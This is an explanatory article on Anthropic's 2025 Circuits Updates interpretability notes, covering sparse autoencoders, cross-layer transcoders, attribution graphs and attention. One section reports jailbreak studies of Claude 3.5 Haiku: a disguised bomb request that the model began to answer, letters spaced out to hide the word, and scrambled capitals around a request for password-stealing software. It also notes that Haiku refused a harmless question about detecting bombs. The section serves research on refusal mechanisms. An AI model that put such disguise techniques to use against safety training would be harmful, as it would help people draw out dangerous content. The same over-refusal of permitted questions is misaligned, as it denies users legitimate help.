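# Anthropic's 2025 Circuits Updates: preliminary and negative results in interpretability research

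## What the 2025 notes were and the method they built on

*Circuits Updates* is a series of short research notes by the interpretability team at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models. The team works in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to describe the computations inside neural networks in terms people can understand. The team has published papers on its own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread, since 2021 and the Updates since 2023. In 2025 it published seven Updates and six similar stand-alone notes. Several of these thirteen pieces describe experiments that failed, worked only partly, or gave results the team could not explain.

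The January issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) opens with a request to treat the results like those of "a colleague sharing some thoughts or preliminary experiments" at a lab meeting. The team repeated this request in the other six issues. Some items were early work that the team expected to publish more about within months, and others were minor points it never expected to write up as a paper.

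The team's full papers are much larger projects. The same 27 people signed both of the March 2025 papers that most of the notes build on, and those papers contain quantitative evaluations, appendices and long discussions of the method's limitations. Between one and six people signed each item in the Updates, and some items rest on a single prompt. The January page carries a notice that its first version gave a wrong formula, and in May the researcher Neel Nanda pointed the team to two related studies that an April item had left out. An item on a failed experiment usually describes one attempt with one set of choices, so it is weaker evidence that an approach cannot work than a full paper on the same failure would be.

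The table lists all thirteen pieces. The dates come from the site's feed, which an automated account relays as RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*. In August and September the team called the Updates monthly, but it issued none in February, March, May, June or December. After November it paused the series until mid-2026, resuming with the May issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026).

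| Date in 2025 | Note | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January | *Circuits Updates*, January | A recipe for training sparse autoencoders, the team's basic tool for finding concepts in a model |
| 19 February | *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* | Comparing two models by means of one shared set of concepts |
| 28 April | *Progress on Attention* | A progress report on how models move information between words |
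| 29 April | *Circuits Updates*, April | A failed attempt to trick a model into explaining bomb-making; units that are active on a large share of all text; career advice |
| 25 July | *Circuits Updates*, July | An older mathematical framework in newer terms; a review of interpretability work on biology models |
| 25 July | *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* | A new design for the networks that stand in for a model's layers |
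| 29 July | *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* | Connections between concepts that do no useful work |
| 31 July | *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* | A method for explaining why a model looks back at particular words |
| 7 August | *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* | How a stand-in network can get the right result in the wrong way |
| 28 August | *Circuits Updates*, August | How a persona changes a model's answer |
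| 29 September | *Circuits Updates*, September | Concepts shared between languages, and the effect of text length |
| 24 October | *Circuits Updates*, October | Visual concepts in drawings made of text or code; better starting values for sparse autoencoders |
| 26 November | *Circuits Updates*, November | "Harm pressure" in multiple-choice questions |

### Features and sparse autoencoders

The models in these notes are transformers, which split text into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and compute, at each position, a probability for every possible next token. Each position has a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Attention layers move information from earlier positions to later ones. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at each position separately, using many simple units called neurons.

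Interpreting such a model neuron by neuron mostly fails, because a typical neuron responds to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many concepts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) calls this mismatch between neurons and concepts a major impediment to understanding language models.

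Researchers therefore look for features in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A feature is a direction in these activations, or a unit in a helper network, that is meant to represent one concept, such as the word "digital" or the state of Texas. The standard tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a helper network trained on the activations. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of feature values, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder approximates the original vector from the few that are not. Researchers hope that if only a few units can be active at once, each will come to represent something a person can recognise, and many do.

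The recipe that Anthropic published in January shows what the training involves. The network learns by making this sum as small as possible:

loss = ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ · Σᵢ tanh(c · |fᵢ| · ‖dᵢ‖) + a small penalty on inactive features

Here y is the vector to rebuild and ŷ is the network's output, so ‖y − ŷ‖² is the reconstruction error. The tanh sum is the sparsity penalty, in which fᵢ is the value of feature i and dᵢ is the vector that the decoder contributes for it. The tanh function rises steeply from zero and levels off at one, so switching a feature on adds to the penalty, but making an active feature stronger adds little more. The sum therefore comes close to a count of active features. The penalty includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because the network could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking all its feature values and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate.

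The penalty on inactive features deals with dead features, which never become active on any text. A feature below its activation threshold has no effect on the output, so the reconstruction error gives no training signal to revive it. The penalty provides one by adding to the loss for each inactive feature according to how far it falls short of its threshold. Its coefficient is tiny, 3 × 10⁻⁶, because almost every feature is inactive at any given moment and the penalties add up. The six authors found it extremely helpful.

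They also gave starting values, learning rates and a schedule in which the weight λ rises from zero over the whole of training. They wrote that they had not extensively ablated these decisions, that is, removed or changed them one at a time to see the effect of each. The text gives the typical value of λ as around 10 in one paragraph and 20 in another. Outside groups could start from the recipe, as the authors hoped they would, but they could not learn from it which of its parts matter.

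The October 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* returns to the starting values. In it, four members of the team replace random starting weights with weights based on real data. For an SAE with n features, they draw n activation vectors at random, subtract the mean, blend each vector with random noise, and use the results as the encoder's initial weights. The decoder starts as the encoder's transpose. A model's activations cluster in certain directions, and this method starts the features near those clusters.

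The team compared results by L0, the average number of features active at once, and by the mean squared error (MSE) of the reconstruction. Lower is better for both, and improving one often worsens the other, but here both improved. The team tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 that had only been pretrained. In the largest SAE, which had 524,000 features, L0 fell by about 17% and MSE by about 4%. The gains were much smaller for a crosscoder, a kind of SAE that covers several layers or several models at once, where L0 fell by about 1% and MSE by 2.3%. None of the variations the team tried consistently beat the simple version. Ten days after publication, the team added a credit to earlier work on the idea by a researcher named Peigné and described its own contribution as showing that the method works in real models.

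### From a model to an attribution graph

An SAE can show which concepts are active at some point in a model, but not how one concept leads to another. On 27 March 2025 the team published two papers on that problem. *Circuit Tracing* sets out the method and tests it mainly on a small 18-layer model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. For one prompt and one output token, the method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced other features and the output.

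The work begins with a replacement for the MLP layers. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to predict a layer's output from the layer's input and can therefore stand in for the layer. The two papers use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

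In this formula, ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted MLP output at layer ℓ, a(k) is the list of feature values at layer k, and D(k→ℓ) is the matrix that maps layer k's features to the output of layer ℓ. All layers train together to minimize a reconstruction error and a tanh penalty like those in the January recipe. The largest CLTs had 10 million features for the 18-layer model and 30 million for Haiku.

The cross-layer design makes the graphs shorter because models often strengthen the same concept over many layers in a row. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", one-layer transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, each feeding the next. The CLT collapsed them all into features at layer 1.

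The replacement model is the original model with the CLT in place of its MLP layers. Its errors compound from layer to layer, so for each prompt the team builds a corrected version, the local replacement model. *Circuit Tracing* describes the procedure. The team runs the original model on the prompt and records the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws from each earlier one, and the denominators by which the model rescales the residual stream. It holds both fixed at their recorded values. At every position and layer, it then adds back the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's prediction. These differences become the graph's error nodes. The corrected model reproduces the original's output on that prompt exactly, but it would do so however poor the features were, since the error nodes make up for whatever the features miss.

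The freezing has a mathematical purpose. With the attention patterns and denominators fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear: if the source feature doubles, so does its contribution to the target. The researchers can then assign each pair of features an edge,

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t),

where a(s) is the value of the source feature on this prompt and w(s→t) adds up all the direct routes from source to target through the residual stream and the frozen attention. Suppose a "Texas" feature has the value 4 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5. The edge between them is then 2. The edges that arrive at a feature sum to its total input before the threshold applies, which leaves nothing unaccounted for. Besides features, the graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, for the likeliest output tokens and for the errors. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a trail that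 leads back to one stops there.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, the team estimates how much each node influences the output along all paths combined. It takes the absolute values of the edge weights, scales them so that each node's inputs sum to one, and arranges them in a matrix M. The series M + M² + M³ + … adds up the one-step paths, the two-step paths and so on. The team then removes nodes with little total influence. The default settings remove about nine nodes in ten and reduce the behaviour explained by about 20%.

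The remaining graph often still has hundreds of nodes, so the researchers manually group features that play the same role on a given prompt into "supernodes". For example, when the small model completes the acronym of a "National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to the word "digital". Only the initial D matters for this task, so the researchers group the three into one supernode. They also tried clustering features automatically, but no method covered all the groupings they needed.

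A finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model. The team tests it by steering, which means raising or lowering features in the original model and watching what changes. Lindsey and colleagues introduce the procedure with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features feed "Texas" features, which combine with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin". A direct edge also runs from "Dallas" to "Austin", bypassing the "Texas" features. When the team suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When the team replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from another prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

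### Limits that the two papers declared

The plainest measure of how much the features capture is how well the replacement model matches the original without its corrections. Ameisen and colleagues found that, with the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the two had the same most likely next token on 50% of test prompts. To leave out trivial cases, they counted only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. The CLT for Haiku, used in the case studies, fits its model less closely, with a reconstruction error of 21.7% and an average of 235 active features per token, compared with 11.5% and 88 for the 18-layer model.

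How often the graphs were of use is harder to pin down. Lindsey and colleagues report "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The figure rests on their own impression, and they call it difficult to quantify. They also describe their published examples as success cases and as a biased sample. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* they list the situations in which the method gives no insight:

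- reasoning that runs over several sentences, with no single decisive token from which to trace back;
- prompts of more than about a hundred tokens;
- long chains of internal steps, because the tracing loses information at each one;
- obscure names or disguised wording, for which the CLT has learned no features;
- questions about why a model did *not* do something, since the graph shows only active features;
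- outputs that copy a word from earlier in the prompt.

The method explains copying poorly because it freezes the attention patterns. If a passage mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph shows little more than a link from the earlier "Sally" to the output. It doesn't explain why the model went back to that word, which is the interesting part. Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. Asked when the Second World War ended, Haiku picks option B, 1945. The graph traces the answer to the tokens of option B but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

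Ameisen and colleagues disguised a request for password-stealing software by writing it in scrambled capitals, and Haiku refused it. Nearly all the nodes over the scrambled text were error nodes, so the team could not trace where the refusal came from.

Features can also be narrower than the concepts people care about. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. Each feature covered only some of the prompts, and larger CLTs had narrower features. Researchers can work around this by grouping features into supernodes by hand, one prompt at a time, but this makes it hard to tell whether a mechanism carries over from one prompt to another.

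A more basic doubt is whether the replacement is mechanistically faithful, meaning that it computes its output in the same way as the original layers. Training rewards the CLT only for the right result. If the original model builds up the concept in the Copenhagen example layer by layer, the short path in the CLT graph misdescribes it. Ameisen and colleagues measured the problem in two ways. First, they switched off one feature in the original model and recorded the effect on another. These effects correlated fairly well, at 0.72, with the influence of the first feature on the second in the graph. Second, they made matching changes in the original model and in the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They became less similar over further layers.

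The steering tests in the case studies are more lenient than they look. Lindsey and colleagues typically changed whole supernodes at once, tried several layers, and used the layer with the largest effect. They often had to push features far beyond their natural values, which they take as a sign that the features they had identified were only part of the mechanism. Some of the agreement between the tests and the graph is also automatic, because the steering technique holds part of the network at preset values, and direct effects within that part cannot contradict the graph. They therefore put most weight on changes in the model's output, such as the switch from Austin to Sacramento.

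They were similarly careful about safety audits. They wrote that if a search with attribution graphs found no dangerous reasoning in a model, that should lower suspicion only very modestly, because there was a significant chance the method had missed it.

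## A refusal the attribution graph could not explain, and other checks on the Biology paper

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses to explain how to make a bomb. When a user asks directly, features for "bomb" combine with the word "make" to activate "making a bomb" features. These activate features for harmful requests, which promote "I", the usual first word of Haiku's refusals. The team compared this with a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safety training) that disguised the word "bomb". Haiku worked out the word and began to comply before stopping itself. Just after it wrote the word, the "making a bomb" features were still inactive. Artificially activating one of them at that point could make Haiku refuse at once, but activating features for bombs in general never raised the chance of a refusal above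 6%. The researchers took this as evidence that Haiku refuses when it recognises a request to make a bomb, and that the subject of bombs alone does not trigger a refusal.

### The failed jailbreak

In the April issue of *Circuits Updates*, Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic applied the same method to a failed jailbreak. The user gives the word as four separate letters, tells Haiku to put them together, and asks how to make one. Haiku refuses. Chen and Lindsey had meant to use this prompt as a baseline for the successful jailbreak and expected it to bring Haiku closer to complying than the direct question did.

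They traced the refusal back from the word "I". The graph contained features that join the letters into "bomb", then features for weapons, then features for harmful requests, but none that seemed specific to making a bomb. An early feature on the word "make" weakly promoted one harmful-request feature, but in general the "bomb" features fed the harmful-request features directly.

Haiku should not have refused on that basis under the earlier explanation. If "make" hardly mattered, as the graph implied, Haiku should also respond in the same way to a different verb. Chen and Lindsey tested this by changing "make" to "detect", which made the request harmless, and Haiku still refused. It opened with almost the same sentence as before, declining to give advice about "creating explosives or weapons", although the user had not asked for any. The table shows Haiku's responses in the two studies.

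| How the prompt gives the word | Asked how to make a bomb | Asked how to detect a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Written normally | Refuses | Answers |
| As four separate letters | Refuses | Refuses |
| Disguised as in the successful jailbreak | Begins to comply, then stops | Answers |

Haiku also refused when the spaced letters appeared in an otherwise ordinary question about detecting a bomb, without the instruction to put them together. The spelling alone was enough to cause a refusal, so the attempted disguise made Haiku more cautious. Chen and Lindsey give one response to each prompt, so the comparison shows the direction of the effect but not its size. They credit the graph with the discovery because they would not otherwise have thought to look for this effect, though confirming it took only a few prompts and no access to the model's internals.

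They then drew a second graph to find out why Haiku wrote "creating" when it was asked about detection. According to this graph, the word came from the "bomb" concept together with a tendency to name something harmful. Haiku had begun with "I do not provide", so it had to finish the sentence with something it would refuse to do, and making bombs fitted. In the successful jailbreak, Lindsey and his co-authors had seen the same pressure to finish a sentence have the opposite effect, keeping Haiku compliant until the sentence ended.

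Steering supported this account. When Chen and Lindsey set the "say 'bomb'" features to minus ten times their normal strength, the "say 'making'" features fell to 1% of their original activation. Haiku then declined to help with "identifying or detecting specific individuals or groups", which it normally refuses but has nothing to do with bombs. When they suppressed the "assistant refusing" features to the same degree, the "say 'making'" features switched off entirely and Haiku continued with "bomb detection", which describes the question correctly but is not something Haiku normally refuses to discuss. Both tests concern the choice of a word in the middle of a refusal, so they don't explain why Haiku began to refuse.

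The method did not answer that question. One "bomb" feature promoted several of the harmful-request features, but it was more active on the normally written question about detecting a bomb, which Haiku answers, so it could not be the whole cause. When Chen and Lindsey set that feature aside and traced the early harmful-request features back, they found mainly error nodes, which cannot be traced further. They speculated that the spaced letters resemble jailbreaks that Haiku had learned to refuse in training. A feature for obscured text that promoted the harmful-request features would have supported this idea, but they found none.

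Some of the influence of the word "make" could have passed unseen through the error nodes, so the absence of "making a bomb" features from the graph is, on its own, weak evidence that the verb mattered little. The refusal of the harmless question is better evidence.

Unusual spelling may be causing the trouble, as it seems to have done with the request in scrambled capitals that Ameisen and colleagues could not trace. Some related evidence comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derived conditions that the features of an ideally trained SAE must meet. Real SAEs met these conditions on their training dataset but failed them more and more as the test data became less similar to it. A transcoder trained mostly on ordinary text could well have the same weakness.

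Researchers have since reduced the errors but not eliminated them. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), a transcoder selects its most active features across all layers together, so some layers can use more features than others. This improved the reconstruction, and the resulting graphs scored higher on replacement and completeness, which measure how much of a graph runs through features rather than error nodes. These scores are averages, so a strangely spelled prompt may still be untraceable.

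### Misleading pictures of a feature

The claim that no feature in the graph was specific to making a bomb depends on correct labels. Researchers label a feature by reading its visualization, a collection of text passages on which the feature is strongly active. In the published graph, the passages for several features seemed to be about making bombs, which appeared to contradict the note. Chen and Lindsey explain in an appendix that the public visualizations were misleading because they drew on an open-source dataset that was too narrow. They had labelled the features using internal visualizations.

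To show this, they wrote more varied prompts for a feature in the "bomb" group and compared its activation with the highest value in the public visualization. The activation reached 115% of that value on a username beginning with "bombay", 114% on a question about the slang meaning of "bomb", and 112% on a request for a meme about the bomb emoji. It reached only 89% on "How to make a bomb", slightly less than on a line of Python code that defines a class called "Bomb". The feature responds to the word in almost any setting, but the public passages happened to show only one.

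A second feature, for harmful requests, was harder to interpret. No short prompt activated it as strongly as the top public passages did, but asking what a well-known bomb-making manual contains activated it about as much as asking for instructions. The two researchers recommend considering what kinds of text a visualization might lack and testing new prompts, either written by hand or generated automatically. These checks take time, and a graph can have hundreds of features to label.

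### Features that are active on much of the text

A visualization is especially hard to read when a feature is active almost everywhere. SAEs and transcoders usually contain a few such dense features, and the team had often assumed they were noise. In the same April issue, Brian Chen and Josh Batson of Anthropic examined the ten densest features in the 30-million-feature transcoder behind the Biology paper and found a plausible interpretation for six. Many marked basic elements of text, such as content words, newlines, commas, and places where a sentence or clause might end.

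Chen and Batson had reason to be surprised that such broad features survived in so large a transcoder. This led them to suspect that all ten features, including the four they could not interpret, play some understandable role. That is still a guess, and they call their interpretations of the other six "best attempts".

Other groups had found pairs of dense SAE features with nearly opposite directions. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reported such pairs among the densest features in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. The less active member of each pair seemed meaningless, and the paper attributed the pairs to a failure of training. Two workshop papers in 2025 challenged that view. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, by Sun and others, reported that most dense features have an opposite that is never active at the same time. Retraining from a different random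 start gave different features that together covered the same set of directions. *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, by Stolfo and others, found that the two members of a pair work together to reconstruct one direction in the residual stream.

The two groups then collaborated on *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025), which cites the April note. They removed the directions covered by dense features from the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and trained a new SAE on what remained. Hardly any dense features appeared. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features, the dense ones appeared again. The density therefore comes from the model rather than from SAE training. Some of the dense features they identified track the position in a sentence or paragraph, and others regulate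 how confident the model's prediction is. They explained fewer than half of the dense features.

An SAE's feature values cannot be negative. If a model stores a quantity that is nearly always present and can point either way along a line, the SAE therefore needs a pair of features, one for each direction. Dorrell obtained such pairs from the training objective alone, in a simplified case where all the data lie on a single line.

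Chen and Batson looked for the same pairs among their transcoder features but found none. They compared the features' decoder vectors by cosine similarity, which is −1 for opposite vectors. The features for content words, newlines and commas had similarities of about 0.5. The two features most nearly opposite in meaning, one for places where a sentence is unlikely to end and one for places where it might, had a similarity of only −0.14. Chen and Batson attribute the difference to what the tools do. An SAE feature describes part of an activation, so two opposite features can together describe one line. A transcoder feature describes a step from a layer's input to its output, and one step need not have another that undoes it. The explanation is sensible, but it rests on ten features from one transcoder. It also means that findings about dense features in SAEs do not automatically apply to attribution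 graphs.

Dense transcoder features can be quite different in another model. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), which studied models trained on several languages, found that most of the high-frequency features were tied to a particular language.

### Overlap between English and French

Features that are active almost everywhere can distort a count of the features two texts share, and the Biology paper relied on such a count. To measure how much Haiku uses the same concepts in different languages, Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on many topics, had Claude translate them, and listed every feature active anywhere in each version. They then divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in at least one. If 300 features are active in the English text, 300 in the French and 200 in both, the overlap is 200/400,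 or 0.5. As a baseline, they compared unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. The overlap between translations was greatest in the middle layers, and greater in Haiku than in a smaller model.

In September, Adam Jermyn and Wes Gurnee of Anthropic returned to this result and noticed that the overlap rose with the length of the text. They thought the rise could be an artefact, with the score dominated by stray activations or by features unrelated to meaning, such as those for position in a text. Alternatively, the model might build up a fuller representation of the content as it reads, and this representation might be much the same in both languages. They expected the second explanation to be right, but ran two controls to check.

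Both controls compare single sentences, because the last sentences of a paragraph are on average no longer than the first. If the rise is an artefact, a sentence's position should make no difference. If the model's representation becomes fuller, the last sentences of a paragraph and its translation should overlap more than the first. The last sentences of unrelated texts should then overlap less than the first, because the more fully the model represents two different subjects, the less those representations should have in common.

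| Sentences compared | Prediction if the rise is an artefact | Prediction if the representation becomes fuller | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| From an English paragraph and its French translation | Equal overlap | More overlap between last sentences | More between last sentences |
| From unrelated English and French texts | Equal overlap | More overlap between first sentences | More between first sentences |

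The two results are stronger together. Features that mark a late position in a text could raise the overlap between matching last sentences, but they would also raise it between unrelated last sentences, where the overlap fell. Features that mark the start of a text could make unrelated first sentences look alike, which weakens the result for unrelated texts. But those features would also make matching first sentences look more alike, so they cannot explain the result with translations.

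The controls do not show how much of the original rise was real. The Biology paper's measure counts a feature if it is active anywhere in a text, so a longer text gives every feature more chances to be active by accident in both versions. Jermyn and Gurnee held sentence length steady and showed that earlier context has an effect of its own, but they did not rule out that stray activations also contributed to the original rise. It is also unclear whether the model has "a richer understanding" by the end, as they put it. Features for the subject of a paragraph may simply stay active after earlier sentences activate them.

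*A Universal Vibe?* (2026) used a stricter test for accidental overlap. It listed the 100 features most associated with slang in each of English, Hebrew and Russian. Nine features at one layer and ten at another were on all three lists. It then shuffled the labels "slang" and "literal" 10,000 times while leaving every feature's activity unchanged. Features active on much of the text were therefore as likely as before to appear on several lists. The shuffled lists shared 0.74 features on average and never more than seven. A similar test of the English and French texts would show how much overlap frequently active features alone produce.

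English and French are also an easy pair because they share an alphabet and much of their vocabulary. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), features for toxic language overlapped most between related languages, especially European ones, and much less between distant ones. However, relatedness does not reliably predict overlap. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, the features tied to Chinese and Arabic overlapped by 86.6%, and those tied to French and German by 78.1%. Overlap also depends on the model. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that Google's Gemma shared about 90% of its features between languages, while in Alibaba's Qwen models the shared fraction rose steadily from the early layers to the late ones.

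### A persona studied through one prompt

Of these notes, the one in the August issue of *Circuits Updates* has the narrowest evidence. Isaac Kauvar of Anthropic presented it as an example of what one can learn from a single attribution graph. He told Claude 3.5 Haiku that it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. Haiku replied that it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. When given no persona, or told it was a graduate student, it correctly answered 3√3.

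In the graph, features for "preschool student" lead to features for children of that age, although the prompt doesn't mention children or an age. These lead to features for role-playing as a child, which strengthen the features for "I don't know". The path resembles one in the Biology paper. Lindsey and colleagues found there that "can't answer" features are active by default in conversations and that features for familiar subjects suppress them.

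Kauvar tested parts of the path by steering. Haiku normally says that it is an AI made by Anthropic when asked its age, but it said it was five years old when one of the child features was set to three times its strength. This confirms that the feature can produce childlike answers, but not that it caused the reply about the square root. A test of another feature, for problems that "cannot easily be solved", comes closer to showing a cause. That feature was active on the question about 27 even with the graduate-student persona, which answered correctly, so it does not prevent an answer by itself. It was inactive on the square root of 25, which the preschooler persona answered. When Kauvar activated it on the question about 25, the preschooler became more likely to decline.

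One prompt can show that a mechanism exists, which is why Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies "existence proofs". But it cannot show how often Haiku uses the mechanism, or whether Haiku would fail to answer in the same way when playing a pirate or a medieval monk. Kauvar's evidence also does not settle whether Haiku worked out 3√3 and held it back or never worked it out. Larger samples can show how often something happens. For example, Anthropic's team put together 129 two-choice questions to study wrong answers to users with harmful aims. In the *assistant axis* study, researchers working with Anthropic mapped a "persona space" from the activity of several open-weight models and linked Assistant-like behaviour to a pattern within it. This map covers many characters at once, but it does not trace the steps that lead one of them to say "I don't know".

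## Why a model attends where it does: failed attempts and a partial answer

The March graphs froze attention patterns, so they could not explain why a model attends where it does. In *Progress on Attention* (April 2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues called this the core remaining problem in understanding attention. The team had made attention a priority the year before, but most of what it had tried since had not answered the question.

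An attention layer consists of many heads that work in parallel, and each head has two parts. The QK circuit determines where the head looks. From the current position (the query), it computes a score for that position and every earlier one (the keys):

score(q, k) = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k

Here x_q and x_k are the residual-stream vectors at the query and key positions, and W_QK is a learned matrix. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, called the attention pattern. The OV circuit determines what information the head moves. It multiplies the vector at each key position by a second matrix, and the head adds the results, scaled by the attention weights, to the vector at the query position.

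In the July *Circuits Update*, Chris Olah of Anthropic used features to describe induction, in which attention heads continue a pattern from earlier in the text. In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a previous-token head would first add the information "the previous token was Aunt" to "Sally". When "Aunt" appears again, an induction head's QK circuit matches it to that information, so the head attends to "Sally". The head's OV circuit then converts "Sally" into "say Sally". The March graph shows only this copying step, because the matching happens in the QK circuit.

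### Attempts to take attention apart

The team suspected that attention has its own form of superposition, in which one behaviour is spread over several heads and one head takes part in several behaviours. Its first and most ambitious attempt was an attention replacement layer, which had many more heads than the original layer and was trained to reproduce its output. The team hoped that each new head would do one simple thing.

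To keep the heads simple, the team penalised the rank of their QK and OV matrices (the number of independent directions a matrix can handle). In theory, the best penalty would split unrelated word-to-word rules into separate rank-one heads but keep induction, which has to match and copy many different words, in a single head of higher rank. Some heads did follow single rules or perform induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. Jermyn and colleagues thought poor training was the most likely cause. The layer was hard to scale to many heads, the loss had many settings to tune, and they had no clear measure for comparing versions. They shelved the approach, though they still thought it could probably work.

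The team then turned to smaller experiments. A multitoken transcoder (MTC) takes the attention patterns from the original heads, without trying to explain them, and learns features that move between positions along those patterns. Each feature has an encoder that reads one position, a decoder that writes to another, and a list of head loadings, which specify the mixture of original heads that carries it. The team trained MTCs with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model, one layer at a time. Many features were easy to interpret. One attended to whatever broke a pattern, such as a few 2s in a long list of 1s.

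The team also used MTCs to test for attention superposition. When the researchers allowed each feature only one head, L0 was usually two to four times as high at the same reconstruction error, and the features attended more often between words with no apparent connection. Jermyn and colleagues took this as moderate evidence for superposition, but part of the gap may only reflect the extra freedom a mixture of heads gives each feature to fit the data. In a separate experiment, one SAE trained on two layers together reached about half the L0 of two separate SAEs at equal error, which suggested that attention features also span layers.

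The team also expected features with similar head loadings to form many small clusters and a few large ones, with a clear divide between them. They reasoned that a rule linking one particular word to another needs only one OV dimension, while copying arbitrary words needs many. But the cluster sizes followed a smooth power law, and the same happened with the two-layer SAE, so the team gave up the idea that attention features fall into separate families by dimension.

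Only the abandoned replacement layer could have explained how attention patterns form, so the team tried a method it called QK diagonalization. One encoder turns the query vector into a list of features and another does the same for the key vector. The first query feature may interact only with the first key feature, the second with the second, and so on:

score(q, k) ≈ q₁k₁ + q₂k₂ + q₃k₃ + …

Each pair is a QK feature of rank one. The team wanted these features to reproduce the original attention pattern with a normalised error of about 0.25 or less, while using far fewer active features than the head has dimensions. It found no setup that did both. In almost every variation, about 1,000 induction features produced nearly all of the reconstruction, however many features the researchers added. When they trained on a single head, most of the other features were dead. When they trained on several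 heads together, half of the others raised the attention scores and half lowered them, so their effects cancelled out. This was puzzling because training penalises active features, and these did nothing to reduce the error. Jermyn and colleagues suspected that a reasonable number of rank-one features cannot describe attention, and moved on to features of higher rank.

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), a group in Shanghai, had more success with a replacement layer. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* introduced Lorsa, which replaces each attention layer with thousands of heads that each write in a single direction. For Pythia-160M, a small open model with 12 heads per layer, they trained about 6,000 Lorsa heads per layer and let only the 64 most active contribute at each position. In an automated test, the Lorsa heads were about as interpretable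 as SAE features. About a quarter of them were spread over several original heads.

Lorsa made less progress with the QK side. The researchers wanted one-dimensional QK circuits too, but performance fell as they reduced the dimension, and fell faster below the dimension of the original heads. They therefore kept all 64 dimensions and had each group of 64 Lorsa heads share a QK circuit. Most of the heads were inactive. They also looked for Lorsa heads that work in sequence, as previous-token and induction heads do, but their early attempts failed. Two groups using different methods had now had difficulty with small QK circuits. This makes it more likely that the difficulty comes from the models themselves, although training problems could still explain both results.

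### Splitting a score into pairs of features

In July, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, took a simpler approach. They used SAE features, which already describe the residual stream, and worked out how much each pair of features contributes to an attention score. If the query vector is a sum of features uᵢ with values aᵢ, and the key vector is a sum of features vⱼ with values bⱼ, the score expands into

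score(q, k) = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢᵀ W_QK vⱼ) + terms for biases and SAE errors

The researchers call these terms QK attributions and sort them by size. One of their prompts mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ends with "Aunt Mary", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sue". The table uses real feature pairs and invented numbers to show how a head's attention score from the second "Mary" to "Sue" might break down.

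| Feature at the second "Mary" | "Token after 'Mary'" at "Sue" (value 3) | "Name of an aunt or uncle" at "Sue" (value 2) |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" (value 2) | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 | 2 × 2 × 0 = 0 |
| "Name of an aunt or uncle" (value 1) | 1 × 3 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 |

The score of 5 has two independent sources. "Sue" followed "Mary" earlier, and both positions concern the name of an aunt. Kamath and colleagues found strong contributions from these two pairs and none from the mixed pairs.

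The researchers tested the method on prompts that the March graphs could not explain. In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads combined a general search for names with a search for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt/uncle" features on the key side of these heads, Haiku stopped predicting "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt instead. They had to change between 3% and 10% of all heads, possibly because later heads compensate when an earlier one stops attending. They did not address the role of position, which would matter if a text mentioned several aunts.

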